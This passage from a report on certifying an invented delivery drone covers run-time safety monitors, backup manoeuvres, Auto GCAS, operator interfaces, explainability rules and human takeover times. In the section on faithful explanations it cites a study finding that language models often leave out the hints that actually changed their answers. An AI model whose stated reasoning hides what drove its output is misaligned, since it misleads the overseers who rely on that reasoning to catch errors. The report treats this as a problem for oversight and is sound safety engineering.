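They then choose a backup manoeuvre and find the last state from which it still works. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to check speed and direction as well as position, and it must trigger the backup while the manoeuvre can still work.

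A car can stop, but the invented aircraft cannot, so its backup turns away from the school and then circles somewhere safe. Suppose that it is flying straight at the school's outline at 25 m/s with a 10 m/s tailwind, which gives it a ground speed of 35 m/s. The system takes one second to detect the problem and switch. The backup then turns the aircraft through 90 degrees at 30 degrees of bank. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn as

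R = V² / (g × tan φ),

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the bank angle. For the invented aircraft this is 625 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 110 metres. A quarter of a circle of that radius is about 173 metres long, so the turn takes 6.9 seconds. The wind pushes the aircraft towards the school the whole time.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
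|---|---|---|
| Detecting and switching | 35 m/s × 1 s | 35 |
| Turning through 90 degrees | one radius | 110 |
| Wind drift during the turn | 10 m/s × 6.9 s | 69 |
| Error in the measured position | assumed | 10 |
| Total | | about 225 |

The monitor must therefore take over when the aircraft is about 225 metres from the outline. In still air 145 metres would be enough, so a monitor that ignored the wind would let the aircraft fly over the school.

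Even 225 metres is slightly too little. After a 90-degree turn the aircraft points along the edge of the school, but the wind is still carrying it sideways towards the school at 10 m/s. It has to turn another 24 degrees before its own motion cancels the wind, which brings it about 9 metres closer. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft banks instantly. Taking a second to roll into the turn would add roughly 17 metres. A careful maker would calculate about 250 metres before adding any safety margin.

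ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Each extra second moves the invented aircraft's boundary out by 35 metres. The standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, but if the operator took ten seconds to react, instead of the one second in the table, the boundary would move from 225 to 540 metres. A steeper bank brings the boundary closer. At 45 degrees the same calculation gives about 149 metres, but the wings must then carry 41% more than the aircraft's weight, and the aircraft stalls at a higher speed.

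The backup must also give the aircraft a path to follow after the turn. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle, which a fixed-wing aircraft can repeat safely for as long as its battery lasts. But if the aircraft holds a constant bank angle, the wind moves it 277 metres during each 28-second circle. After one circuit it could be over the school it had just avoided. The recovery function therefore has to adjust the bank continually to keep the aircraft over the same ground.

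A fixed line 225 metres from the school is easy to program and verify, but it triggers too often. An aircraft flying parallel to the school at 200 metres in calm weather is in no danger but has already crossed the line. The monitor could instead recalculate the backup's path several times a second and act only when that path would touch the outline. This gives the planner more room, but it depends on the accuracy of the prediction, including its estimate of the wind. ASTM warns that a moving boundary can be imprecise and may need an extra margin. For a slow aircraft in a strong wind, recalculating seems worth the trouble, perhaps with a fixed line much closer to the school as a last resort.

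Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. Suppose one route runs through a 200-metre-wide gap between the school and a hospital that is also closed to the aircraft. The monitor works there, but the aircraft needs 220 metres to fly a full circle even in still air, so the backup cannot turn it round in the gap. ASTM does not allow designers to use the system where coverage is missing, so they must either forbid the gap or write another backup that flies straight through it.

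The last decision is when to return control to the planner. If the monitor does so as soon as the aircraft is safe, the planner may turn towards the school again, and the planner and the backup could alternate until the battery runs down. Engineers can prevent this alternation, called chattering, by latching the switch, so that the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. For the invented aircraft, that condition could be a new route that passes the monitor's check from start to finish.

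### What aircraft have flown

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system continually calculates a recovery path and compares it with the highest ground ahead. When that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

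Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports that by autumn 2010 Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 at 95% confidence. The Air Force began fitting the system to operational aircraft in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

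Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The count seems to date from about 2019. The system was still in use in 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician maintaining its components. The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller whose behaviour nobody can predict. The count does not give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

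Auto GCAS also has an unusually good backup, because a fighter nearly always has empty sky above it and plenty of speed to climb with. But the system needs to know where the aircraft is. The version on the newer F-35 relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. A monitor for the invented aircraft would also need to know its position, so sharing a receiver with the planner is a serious weakness.

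Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from every limit and reaches 1 at a limit. The pilot therefore feels the controls gradually stop responding to dangerous commands. The backup was a level 180-degree turn.

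The team completed 14 tests over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed out of the closed airspace and, in the altitude test, stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the team had modeled. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened rather early near the floor.

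Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. That is a little generous, since ASTM counts any excursion past the outer limit as a failure. They point out a simple remedy, which is to set the commanded limit a little below the real one. (Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.) Their model also ignored the wind, which is a bigger concern for the invented aircraft. A 10 m/s wind is 40% of its airspeed, though it would hardly matter to a fast jet.

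A human pilot flew all these tests, so they do not show how well the method handles the commands of a learned planner. There is less evidence for unmanned aircraft. In an earlier trial of the same method, a small quadrotor, also commanded by a human, stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall. A quadrotor can hover after it stops, which makes its backup much simpler than a fixed-wing aircraft's. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a feasibility study by the German Aerospace Center for low-flying cargo drones, in which the recovery function ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its approved area. Ending the flight is acceptable there because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land, but over a village it would cause the kind of accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

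### What a monitor cannot fix

A monitor can enforce only limits that the aircraft can measure, so it protects closed areas better than it protects people in a landing field. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) attributes many system failures to the inherent difficulty of specifying every requirement correctly and completely, rather than to programming errors. Even a clear rule such as "no people in the field" may depend on learned camera software. If the software's count is zero, the input manager can confirm that zero is a possible number, but it cannot confirm that the field is empty.

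The usual approach is to monitor something measurable that correlates with the danger. The maker could forbid landings within 150 metres of any building or footpath on the map, and add a thermal camera with a few lines of conventional code that reject any field containing warm spots. Neither rule detects people specifically. The map rule would exclude many good fields and still allow one where people were having a picnic far from any mapped feature. The thermal rule would reject fields with cows in them and might miss people on a hot afternoon. Together the rules would probably catch many of the worst choices, and a certifier could read every line of both. That is a good reason to include them, but they would not justify a claim that the aircraft never lands near people.

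The lack of a safe backup is a harder problem. The earlier calculations all assumed a working motor. Once the motor stops, the hypothetical aircraft cannot circle for long, so taking control from the planner helps only if the backup has its own landing site.

The best reply is to prepare the backup before the emergency. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a system can always keep its most recent safe plan in memory and follow it if no better one appears. The plan can come from any source, including an opaque algorithm, as long as a trusted monitor has checked it. For the invented aircraft, the maker could survey landing fields along every route and have the monitor reject any route that goes out of gliding range of them.

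Suppose the aircraft glides 12 metres forward for every metre it descends. From a height of 120 metres, it can stay in the air for about 58 seconds and reach a field 1.4 kilometres away in still air, but only about 860 metres away against a 10 m/s wind, and less if it has to turn first. The company would need a surveyed field roughly every kilometre, which is practical on a regular delivery route but not for deliveries to any address in the county. A surveyed field can still have people in it when the aircraft lands, but the backup has an acceptable place to go, and the choice of landing site depends much less on the planner.

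Backups can also conflict. If the aircraft is about to both hit a hill and enter a closed area, avoiding the hill may take it into the closed area. ASTM requires a fixed order of priority for such cases. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may break the other limit. An integrated backup that considers both dangers together can find a better way out, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The maker could avoid much of this problem by keeping routes away from places where closed areas are near high ground.

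Needless takeovers can make people reject a monitor that works. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false recovery. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. To find out what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers considered a recovery acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

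The invented aircraft has no pilot on board who would be bothered by needless takeovers, so its maker can be more cautious. But needless takeovers still use up battery, may turn the aircraft towards other traffic and can surprise the operator. They can also easily outnumber the necessary ones. The learned planner was assumed to produce about 200 unsafe routes a year across the fleet. If the monitor also took over needlessly once every 100 flight hours, there would be 2,000 false takeovers a year, and an operator would soon assume that any takeover was false.

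Calculating the boundary from the actual wind and heading removes many false takeovers without reducing protection. Auto GCAS also lets pilots choose a less cautious setting or turn the system off, which helped them trust it. That is reasonable for a fighter pilot who can see the ground, but giving a remote operator the same control would be a mistake, because the monitor is the basis for approval and the operator has less information about the situation than the monitor receives.

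Finally, a planner can stay inside every limit and still choose badly. It might send each delivery the long way round, or pick the muddiest of several permitted fields. Lyons and colleagues quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, as saying that certification will have to prove a system's competence at its task as well as its safety, and a monitor cannot prove competence. A poor planner also gives the monitor more chances to fail, because the monitor has to step in every time the planner heads for a closed area. ASTM therefore tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

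The maker can add a check on route quality. A conventional search planner could calculate its own route for each delivery, and the aircraft could fly that route whenever the learned planner's route needs, say, 20% more battery. The company could also record every takeover and withdraw a learned planner that causes too many. Landing sites have no trusted planner for comparison, so the case for the learned planner's choice among the permitted fields still depends on surveys and test results.

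## Specifying and testing what the operator sees

A monitor can keep the invented aircraft out of closed areas, but it cannot determine whether the planner has chosen well among the remaining routes. Aviation has usually left such judgements to a pilot, so the company will be tempted to claim that its remote operator will catch the planner's other mistakes. That claim depends on the operator interface. The maker should state what the interface must achieve and then measure whether it does, just as it would for a sensor. The draft standard for machine learning does not cover human factors, so the interface requirements have to come from elsewhere.

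### What EASA asks of an explanation

Operational explainability means giving the operator understandable, timely and relevant information on how the system reached a result. EASA lists ten objectives for it in the second issue of its concept paper.

The maker first decides how much explanation the operator needs for each output that matters to the operator's task. An unexpected turn needs an explanation, but the autopilot's small corrections do not. The explanation must be clear, unambiguous and relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the operator can use it to assess whether the decision was appropriate. "Route optimised" would fail that test. "Turning north to avoid storm 4 km ahead, 31% battery on arrival" would pass, because the operator can compare it with the weather map and the battery gauge.

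EASA suggests several things that an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions behind the system's training
- the steps in its reasoning, or the weight it gave to each factor
- the features of the situation that it took into account
- any trade-off between cost, operational needs and risk
- the sources of its data

Conventional software could report the hypothetical planner's goal and data sources. The weight the planner gives each factor is much harder to report, because the designer does not know it either.

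The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the operator's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the operator's trust in the system. If the maker offers several levels of detail, the operator should be able to choose among them. EASA observes that an operator who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation. That is probably true, but such an operator is also the most likely to miss a mistake, so the maker should set a minimum level of detail that no operator can switch off.

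Timing matters as much as content. EASA wants the operator to have the information before any action that affects how the flight proceeds, with more detail available on request. In an emergency, it sees no benefit in explaining decisions in real time, so the explanation can come afterwards. Training also counts as a form of explanation, called "latent explainability". For example, an operator who has learned what an aircraft does when its battery is low can work out why it has turned towards a depot.

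The maker must also ensure that each explanation is valid, though EASA suggests no method for showing this. Under the last two objectives, operators need procedures for when the system leaves its operational design domain or confidence in its output is low, and warnings of unsafe conditions early enough to act.

EASA expects the need for explanation to grow as the software gains authority, and to disappear only when there is no user left. One of its examples, at the lower end of level 3, is a person on the ground managing several unmanned aircraft, which is almost exactly the invented operator's job. This person does not watch continuously but can override a decision when necessary, and so must catch up on the situation before intervening. The 2024 paper left detailed guidance for this case to the third issue, which EASA has so far released only as a draft.

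An explanation is only part of human oversight, which EASA describes as a clear and workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. An operator who understands why the aircraft is making a bad turn but has to open three menus to cancel it cannot oversee the aircraft effectively.

All of this is guidance, but the invented aircraft already has to meet a SORA requirement. SORA's safety objectives, reproduced in *Anexo E Niveles de integridad y garantia* (2024), include a human factors evaluation of the interface. The company can base this evaluation on inspection or analysis at SAIL III, but needs demonstrations or simulations at SAIL IV. A company could therefore get approval to fly over villages without testing whether its operators notice a bad route.

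### What the Pentagon asks of a weapon's interface

The US rules for autonomous weapons are shorter and, in one respect, more practical. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* keeps this structure. As an example of an understandable interface, it describes one that makes clear which tasks the operator must do and which the system will do itself. This requirement is useful because an inspector can test it by stopping a simulation at any moment, asking the operator what the aircraft will do next and who has to act, and comparing the answers with what happens.

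The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by and "explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre, in notes for the think tank CNAS (2023), points out that this clause is new and links it to the spread of deep learning, whose networks often lack transparency. The clause does not specify that the relevant personnel include the operator. The manufacturer might reasonably claim to have complied if an engineer at headquarters can explain the system a week later.

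Deactivation is harder for an aircraft than for many other machines because something still has to fly the aircraft after the operator switches off the planner. The off switch must therefore hand control to the backup. Before the operator presses it, the interface should show where the backup will take the aircraft.

These requirements may soon change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same Bloomberg report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Monitoring an action already under way leaves the operator less time than approving it beforehand, so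 the interface would matter more under the new doctrine.

### Does supervision need reasons?

A critic could argue that the invented operator cannot supervise the planner, even if the manual describes the role as supervision, because the display does not show the planner's reasons. On this view, supervising a system requires noticing its errors in time to correct them, and a person cannot notice an error without knowing the system's reasons.

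An operator must notice errors in time when nothing else will catch them. The operator does not need to notice a route across the school if the monitor will reject it. The argument therefore applies only to errors that get past the monitor.

The claim that operators must know a system's reasons to notice its errors is much weaker. Operators supervise autopilots without knowing their control laws. If the aircraft should be at 120 metres and the display shows 90, the operator knows that something is wrong. On this view, operators can supervise a system without an explanation of its decisions, provided it behaves predictably within stated limits.

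That view works wherever there is a limit the operator can see, but it fails when a bad decision looks the same as a good one. Suppose the planner sends an aircraft on a three-kilometre detour. The planner may be avoiding a storm, or it may be using a two-hour-old weather report. The line on the map is the same in both cases, and the route breaks no limit.

Even then, the operator may need independent information more than an explanation. With a current weather map beside the route, the operator could see the mistake without knowing how the planner works. Such information has a great advantage over an explanation because it does not come from the component under suspicion. It is less useful for landing sites, where the operator would need a clear view of each field and time to look at it.

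The critic's remaining claim, that the display gives no reasons, is true of the invented aircraft, but the maker could easily add an explanation next month. This might not help, because explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the teams more accurate than they were with the advice alone.

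Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices. People who could see a simple model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its answer. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded the first group. Neither study involved aircraft, and a trained operator may behave differently, but the results are a good reason not to assume that an explanation improves supervision.

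The critic is therefore right about decisions that have no visible limit and that the operator cannot check independently. The choice of landing site is the clearest example. For most routes, a better map and a few alerts would improve supervision more than explaining the planner's reasoning would.

### Watchkeeper and the crews who could not follow it

Conventional software can confuse an operator as much as a neural network can. Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, lands automatically by following written rules. Several have crashed, and the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the UK's armed forces, has published the inquiries.

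In October 2014 the aircraft WK031 crashed while landing at West Wales Airport. Its software registered ground contact while the aircraft was still in the air, then lowered the nose, as its programmers intended after touchdown. The crew had selected a function called Master Override, which disabled a protection that could have aborted the landing.

Another aircraft, WK050, crashed at the same airport in June 2018 after nearly the opposite mistake. It touched down, but the software did not register the contact in time and began an automatic go-around, in which an aircraft climbs away to try the landing again. The crew saw the aircraft going off the runway onto the grass and cut the engine. It was already climbing, and without power it came down beyond the airfield and hit a tree.

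Either of these landing rules could be written in a sentence and was transparent to the designer and, in principle, to the certifier, but the 2018 crew had to act without realising what the software had just decided. They needed to know that the aircraft was going around, but not the reasoning behind that decision. A large alert such as "NO GROUND CONTACT: CLIMBING" might have stopped them from cutting the engine, if they had had time to read it. The 2014 accident also shows why the Pentagon's requirement for clear activation and deactivation is sensible, since a crew that switches off a protection needs to know exactly what it has lost.

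A learned system would have made the accidents harder to investigate. The Watchkeeper inquiries could trace each one to a particular rule, and the manufacturer could change that rule or display its result. If the hypothetical planner chose a bad field, investigators might recover every input and output and still find no rule to correct. With written code, designers can give the operator a true explanation, but they still have to include it in the display.

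### Experiments with plans, reasons and uncertainty

Most experiments on this subject use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the model, which divides what an operator might see into three levels, unrelated to EASA's levels of automation. Level 1 is what the system is doing and intends to do. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the uncertainty in that prediction. The invented display shows only part of level 1. The Watchkeeper crew in 2018 also lacked level 1 information when they needed it most.

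Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, software recommended a best plan and an alternative. They completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the software lacked information that the participant had.

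As transparency increased, participants accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, and their trust in the software rose. Neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed an increase in workload, and they took no longer to decide. This is encouraging for the hypothetical maker, because greater trust alone would not explain why participants rejected more of the bad plans.

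Giving operators more information can also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to guide a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. Software suggested changes of route and was wrong about a third of the time. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, a second saw brief reasons, and a third saw the same reasons and how old the information behind them was. Brief reasons improved performance and made people less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding the age of the information reversed much of the benefit.

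This result matters for the detour based on old weather data. The maker should probably have conventional software check the age of the weather report and alert the operator if it is too old. Printing only the report's time beside the route would leave a busy operator to work out whether a 40-minute-old report is still usable.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent experiment in which participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from imperfect software. They could check its advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. A more transparent display did not improve their accuracy or change their workload, but it did make them check less often. The researchers count this as a benefit because it saves time. For an aircraft over a village, it could equally be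 a warning, because checking the software may be the reason to have an operator.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a similar task to study displays of uncertainty in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. The software labelled its advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. People relied on it less when its confidence was lower, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A confidence label is useful only if the system is wrong much more often when its confidence is low, but the football network would have been highly confident in the crowded field.

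Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised its actions. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had built the information into the main display. Transparency is therefore worth trying, but a maker cannot assume that a detection rate from the literature applies to its own system.

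The experiments also cannot show, in an afternoon, how carefully people read explanations that have been right for a month. In Mercado and colleagues' study, the software was wrong in 37.5% of missions, so participants soon learned to be suspicious. The invented planner produces an unsafe route once in 1,000 flight hours, so an operator watching five aircraft would encounter one about every 200 working hours, or once in five or six weeks. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the most highly automated systems caused the greatest loss of performance when they failed, which suggests that long reliability can make the rare failure worse.

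A different approach, proposed for shipping, is for the interface to show how closely to watch each system instead of explaining its decisions. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Manned and Unmanned Ships*, Searle proposes a score from 0 (no trust) to 4 (complete trust). Before the voyage, experts set an upper limit for each subsystem based on its design, history and maintenance. For example, if maintenance problems reduce a subsystem's reliability to 3, its limit is 3 even if everything else scores 4. During the voyage, software monitors signals such as vibration, spare capacity and communication errors, and combines the scores into one for the whole ship. At a score of 2, the operator should expect the ship to manage only a limited set of activities and should watch it more closely.

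A score like this could help the hypothetical operator decide which of five aircraft to look at. It would detect a failing sensor or a poor data link, but probably not a bad decision by a planner that is working normally. Searle presents it as a concept for further development, not as a tested system.

### Checking that the stated reason is the real one

All these benefits depend on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the system's output. An explanation that sounds sensible but isn't faithful can be worse than none, as the small football network shows.

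The network gives a 300-metre field a score of 6 when it is empty and 14 when there are 20 people in it. Suppose the maker adds software that writes a plausible reason for each choice. It might display "long, level field near route", which is true and would reassure the operator. A faithful explanation would be "high score because 20 people detected", and any operator would reject the field at once. The faithful explanation is useful because its absurdity alerts the operator, and a maker who tunes explanations until operators find them convincing will remove that warning.

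Engineers can test an explanation by changing the factor it mentions. If the display gives the field's length as the reason for the choice, they can shorten the field slightly and see whether the score falls as expected. They should also change factors the explanation leaves out. Removing the 20 people cuts the score from 14 to 6, so the explanation has omitted something important. These tests cannot prove that every future explanation will be faithful, but they can catch a misleading one before it reaches an operator.

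Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, need the same scrutiny. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps showed the outlines of objects in the picture rather than the basis of the network's decision.

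Explanations in fluent English have a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested language models on questions that came with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Later models may do better, but a language model used to explain the planner would also be describing a different network, whose workings it can't observe unless engineers supply them.

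Validating an explanation takes experiments as well as expert judgement. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents control the traffic. It proposes to show the agents' plans as the flight strips that controllers already use, log the agents' behaviour for later review, and validate their explanations by having people assess their planning. The strips are a good idea because controllers can read them quickly. But a controller can only judge whether an explanation makes sense for the situation. To find out whether it matches the agent's computation, engineers also have to change the inputs and observe how the agent responds.

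The safest explanations for the invented aircraft to display are those that conventional software can compute exactly, such as that a route avoids a closed area, that a field is 300 metres long or that the battery will last. These statements describe the choice rather than the network's reasons for it, so the display should label them as checks.

### How much time the operator has

In the calculation for the school, the monitor had to act when the aircraft was about 225 metres from the outline. At 35 m/s over the ground, the aircraft covers that distance in 6.4 seconds, but it needs about 190 metres for the turn, the wind drift and the error in its position. That leaves 35 metres, or one second, for the operator or an automated system to detect the problem and act.

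No operator can reliably do that. The best measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Those drivers were usually responding to an alarm, with the road already in front of them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers under no pressure to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

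The data link adds a delay that drivers do not face. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture sent through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and a command takes another 0.24 seconds to return. Processing and encryption add more. A mobile network is usually faster but may drop out behind a hill. The table uses half a second for the human responses taken from driving, and the same 190 metres for the turn and position error.

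| Who responds | Total delay | Distance from the school at which the warning must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 1 s | 225 m |
| Driver with the average takeover time | 3.2 s | about 300 m |
| Operator who takes ten seconds in all | 10 s | 540 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 26.2 s | about 1,100 m |

These figures show only the scale of the problem, since a remote operator's task differs from a driver's. The operator has to notice the alert, find the right aircraft on a crowded display, understand the situation, choose a response and send it. The maker has to time the whole sequence, from when the error becomes visible to when the aircraft begins to respond. A time that 95% of responses meet is a better basis for a safety case than the average, which about half of the responses will exceed. The slowest 5% should count as failures to intervene.

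Suppose the 95% figure is 15 seconds. An operator who receives a proposed route a minute before the aircraft needs to turn has plenty of time to respond for one aircraft. But if a storm makes the planner reroute five aircraft at once, and the operator handles them one at a time, the fifth response comes after 75 seconds, which is too late. The company can claim credit for at most four aircraft in that situation, unless the unreviewed ones continue on a safe route until the operator reaches them.

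The safety case can count on an operator's intervention only if the interface makes the error visible, the operator has enough time to act even when several aircraft need attention, and the aircraft responds correctly to the command. The company must also have measured how often operators detect such errors. The safety case cannot count on any intervention while the link is down.

If operators caught 80% of the planner's unsafe routes, the rate of uncaught ones would fall from one in 1,000 flight hours to one in 5,000. The company can multiply this by the monitor's failure rate only if the operator and the monitor miss errors independently. A faulty satellite receiver would affect both, because the operator's map shows the same wrong position that the monitor uses. A camera view showing the school directly below would be much more useful than a clearer version of the wrong map.

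### An acceptance test for the interface

Lyons and colleagues recommend testing people and autonomous systems together in a range of scenarios, so that operators learn when to rely on the system. These tests can also produce evidence for a certifier if the maker sets the scenarios, measurements and pass marks beforehand.

For the invented aircraft, 20 trained operators could each supervise five simulated aircraft over several full shifts. They should resemble the people the company will employ, not the engineers who designed the display. The maker would plant errors at unpredictable times and include unusual but correct decisions, so that operators could not do well by rejecting everything strange. Half of the shifts could use the current display and half a version with explanations, to test whether the explanations help.

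| Planted event | What it tests | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| A route crosses a closed area while the monitor is off | Whether operators notice a visible error | They reject the route in time |
| A detour relies on old weather data | Whether they notice an error that looks normal | They check the weather and correct the route |
| The display gives a false but plausible reason for a bad route | Whether explanations make them too trusting | They reject the route despite the reason |
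| The aircraft makes a long but necessary detour | Whether they interfere needlessly | They leave it alone |
| The position on the map is 300 metres out | Whether the interface offers any independent evidence | They notice from the camera, or the company claims no credit |
| Two aircraft need attention while the link to one is failing | Whether they can set priorities | They deal with the urgent aircraft first |

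The main measurements are the detection rate, the time to an effective intervention and the number of false interventions. An operator who notices a bad route but cancels the wrong aircraft has detected the error without fixing it, so the test should record both detection and correction. Workload ratings are also useful, because operators who pass only by working at their limit will probably do worse at the end of a long week.

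Suppose the company wants to claim that operators detect at least 80% of errors, and 20 operators each face ten planted errors. To support the claim at 95% confidence, they must catch about 170 of the 200, or 85%. This assumes that the 200 results are independent, which is optimistic because one inattentive operator may miss most of their ten. The report to the certifier should therefore show the results for each operator and each type of error. Operators could reach 85% overall by catching the visible errors, even if none of them caught the false explanation.

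Even operators who rarely reject a safe route can make far more false interventions than useful ones. If the fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and the planner proposes two routes an hour, operators will see 400,000 routes. About 200 will be unsafe, and operators who catch 80% will stop 160 of them. If they also reject 1% of the safe routes, they will make about 4,000 false interventions, or 25 for every useful one. Each false intervention uses battery and may send the aircraft somewhere less suitable, so the pass mark needs a strict limit on false interventions as well as a minimum for detection.

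Errors are far more common in the test than in real work, and better scenarios cannot change that. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An operator who catches 85% of planted errors in a simulator might do considerably worse after five weeks of real work without an error.

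Airports deal with this problem by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. The drone company could similarly show operators an occasional simulated aircraft with a bad route. The software should remove it as soon as the operator responds, and never add one while a real aircraft needs help. Over a year, the company could measure the detection rate under working conditions, and operators would have a reason to keep looking. If the rate were 50% instead of 80%, the company would have to halve the number of aircraft per operator, improve the display or stop claiming the credit.

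## Certifying decisions taken without an operator

A human pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned aircraft only while the data link works. Webster, Cameron and colleagues argue in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* that unmanned aircraft need some autonomy because, if a human makes every decision, a communications failure could make the aircraft a danger to other traffic.

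If the example aircraft's motor stops behind a hill where there is no mobile signal, its planner has to pick a landing field without an operator's help during a glide of about 58 seconds. An authority therefore has to judge the planner's own choice.

### Outcomes and decisions

Suppose two fields are within reach. Landing in the field by the river has a 2% chance of injuring somebody, and landing in the field by the road has a 0.2% chance. If the planner picks the field by the river and nobody is hurt, it has still taken ten times the necessary risk. Even if it made the same mistake every time, the fleet would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through a year's 20 forced landings without an injury. The planner might also make the right choice, the field by the road, and still hit a child who runs out from behind a hedge at the last moment.

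To tell the two apart, investigators need to know the system's estimate of its situation, which options it had, and which rule or score it used to choose between them. Suppose the aircraft lands beside a football match although an empty field of the same length was within reach. The table shows three records, any of which could explain this accident.

| What the record shows | What went wrong | What the maker should fix |
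|---|---|---|
| The camera software reported nobody in the field | The belief was false | The camera software or its training data |
| It reported 20 people, but the record lists no other field | The system overlooked an option | The search for fields |
| It reported 20 people; the crowded field scored 14 and the empty one 6 | The ranking was wrong | The scoring network |

The recorder should also store the time of each observation and the camera image behind it, because a correct count may be out of date 30 seconds later and the image helps show whether the camera could see the field. If mud covers the camera, a report that the field is empty might be correct by luck, but it is still a bad basis for landing there.

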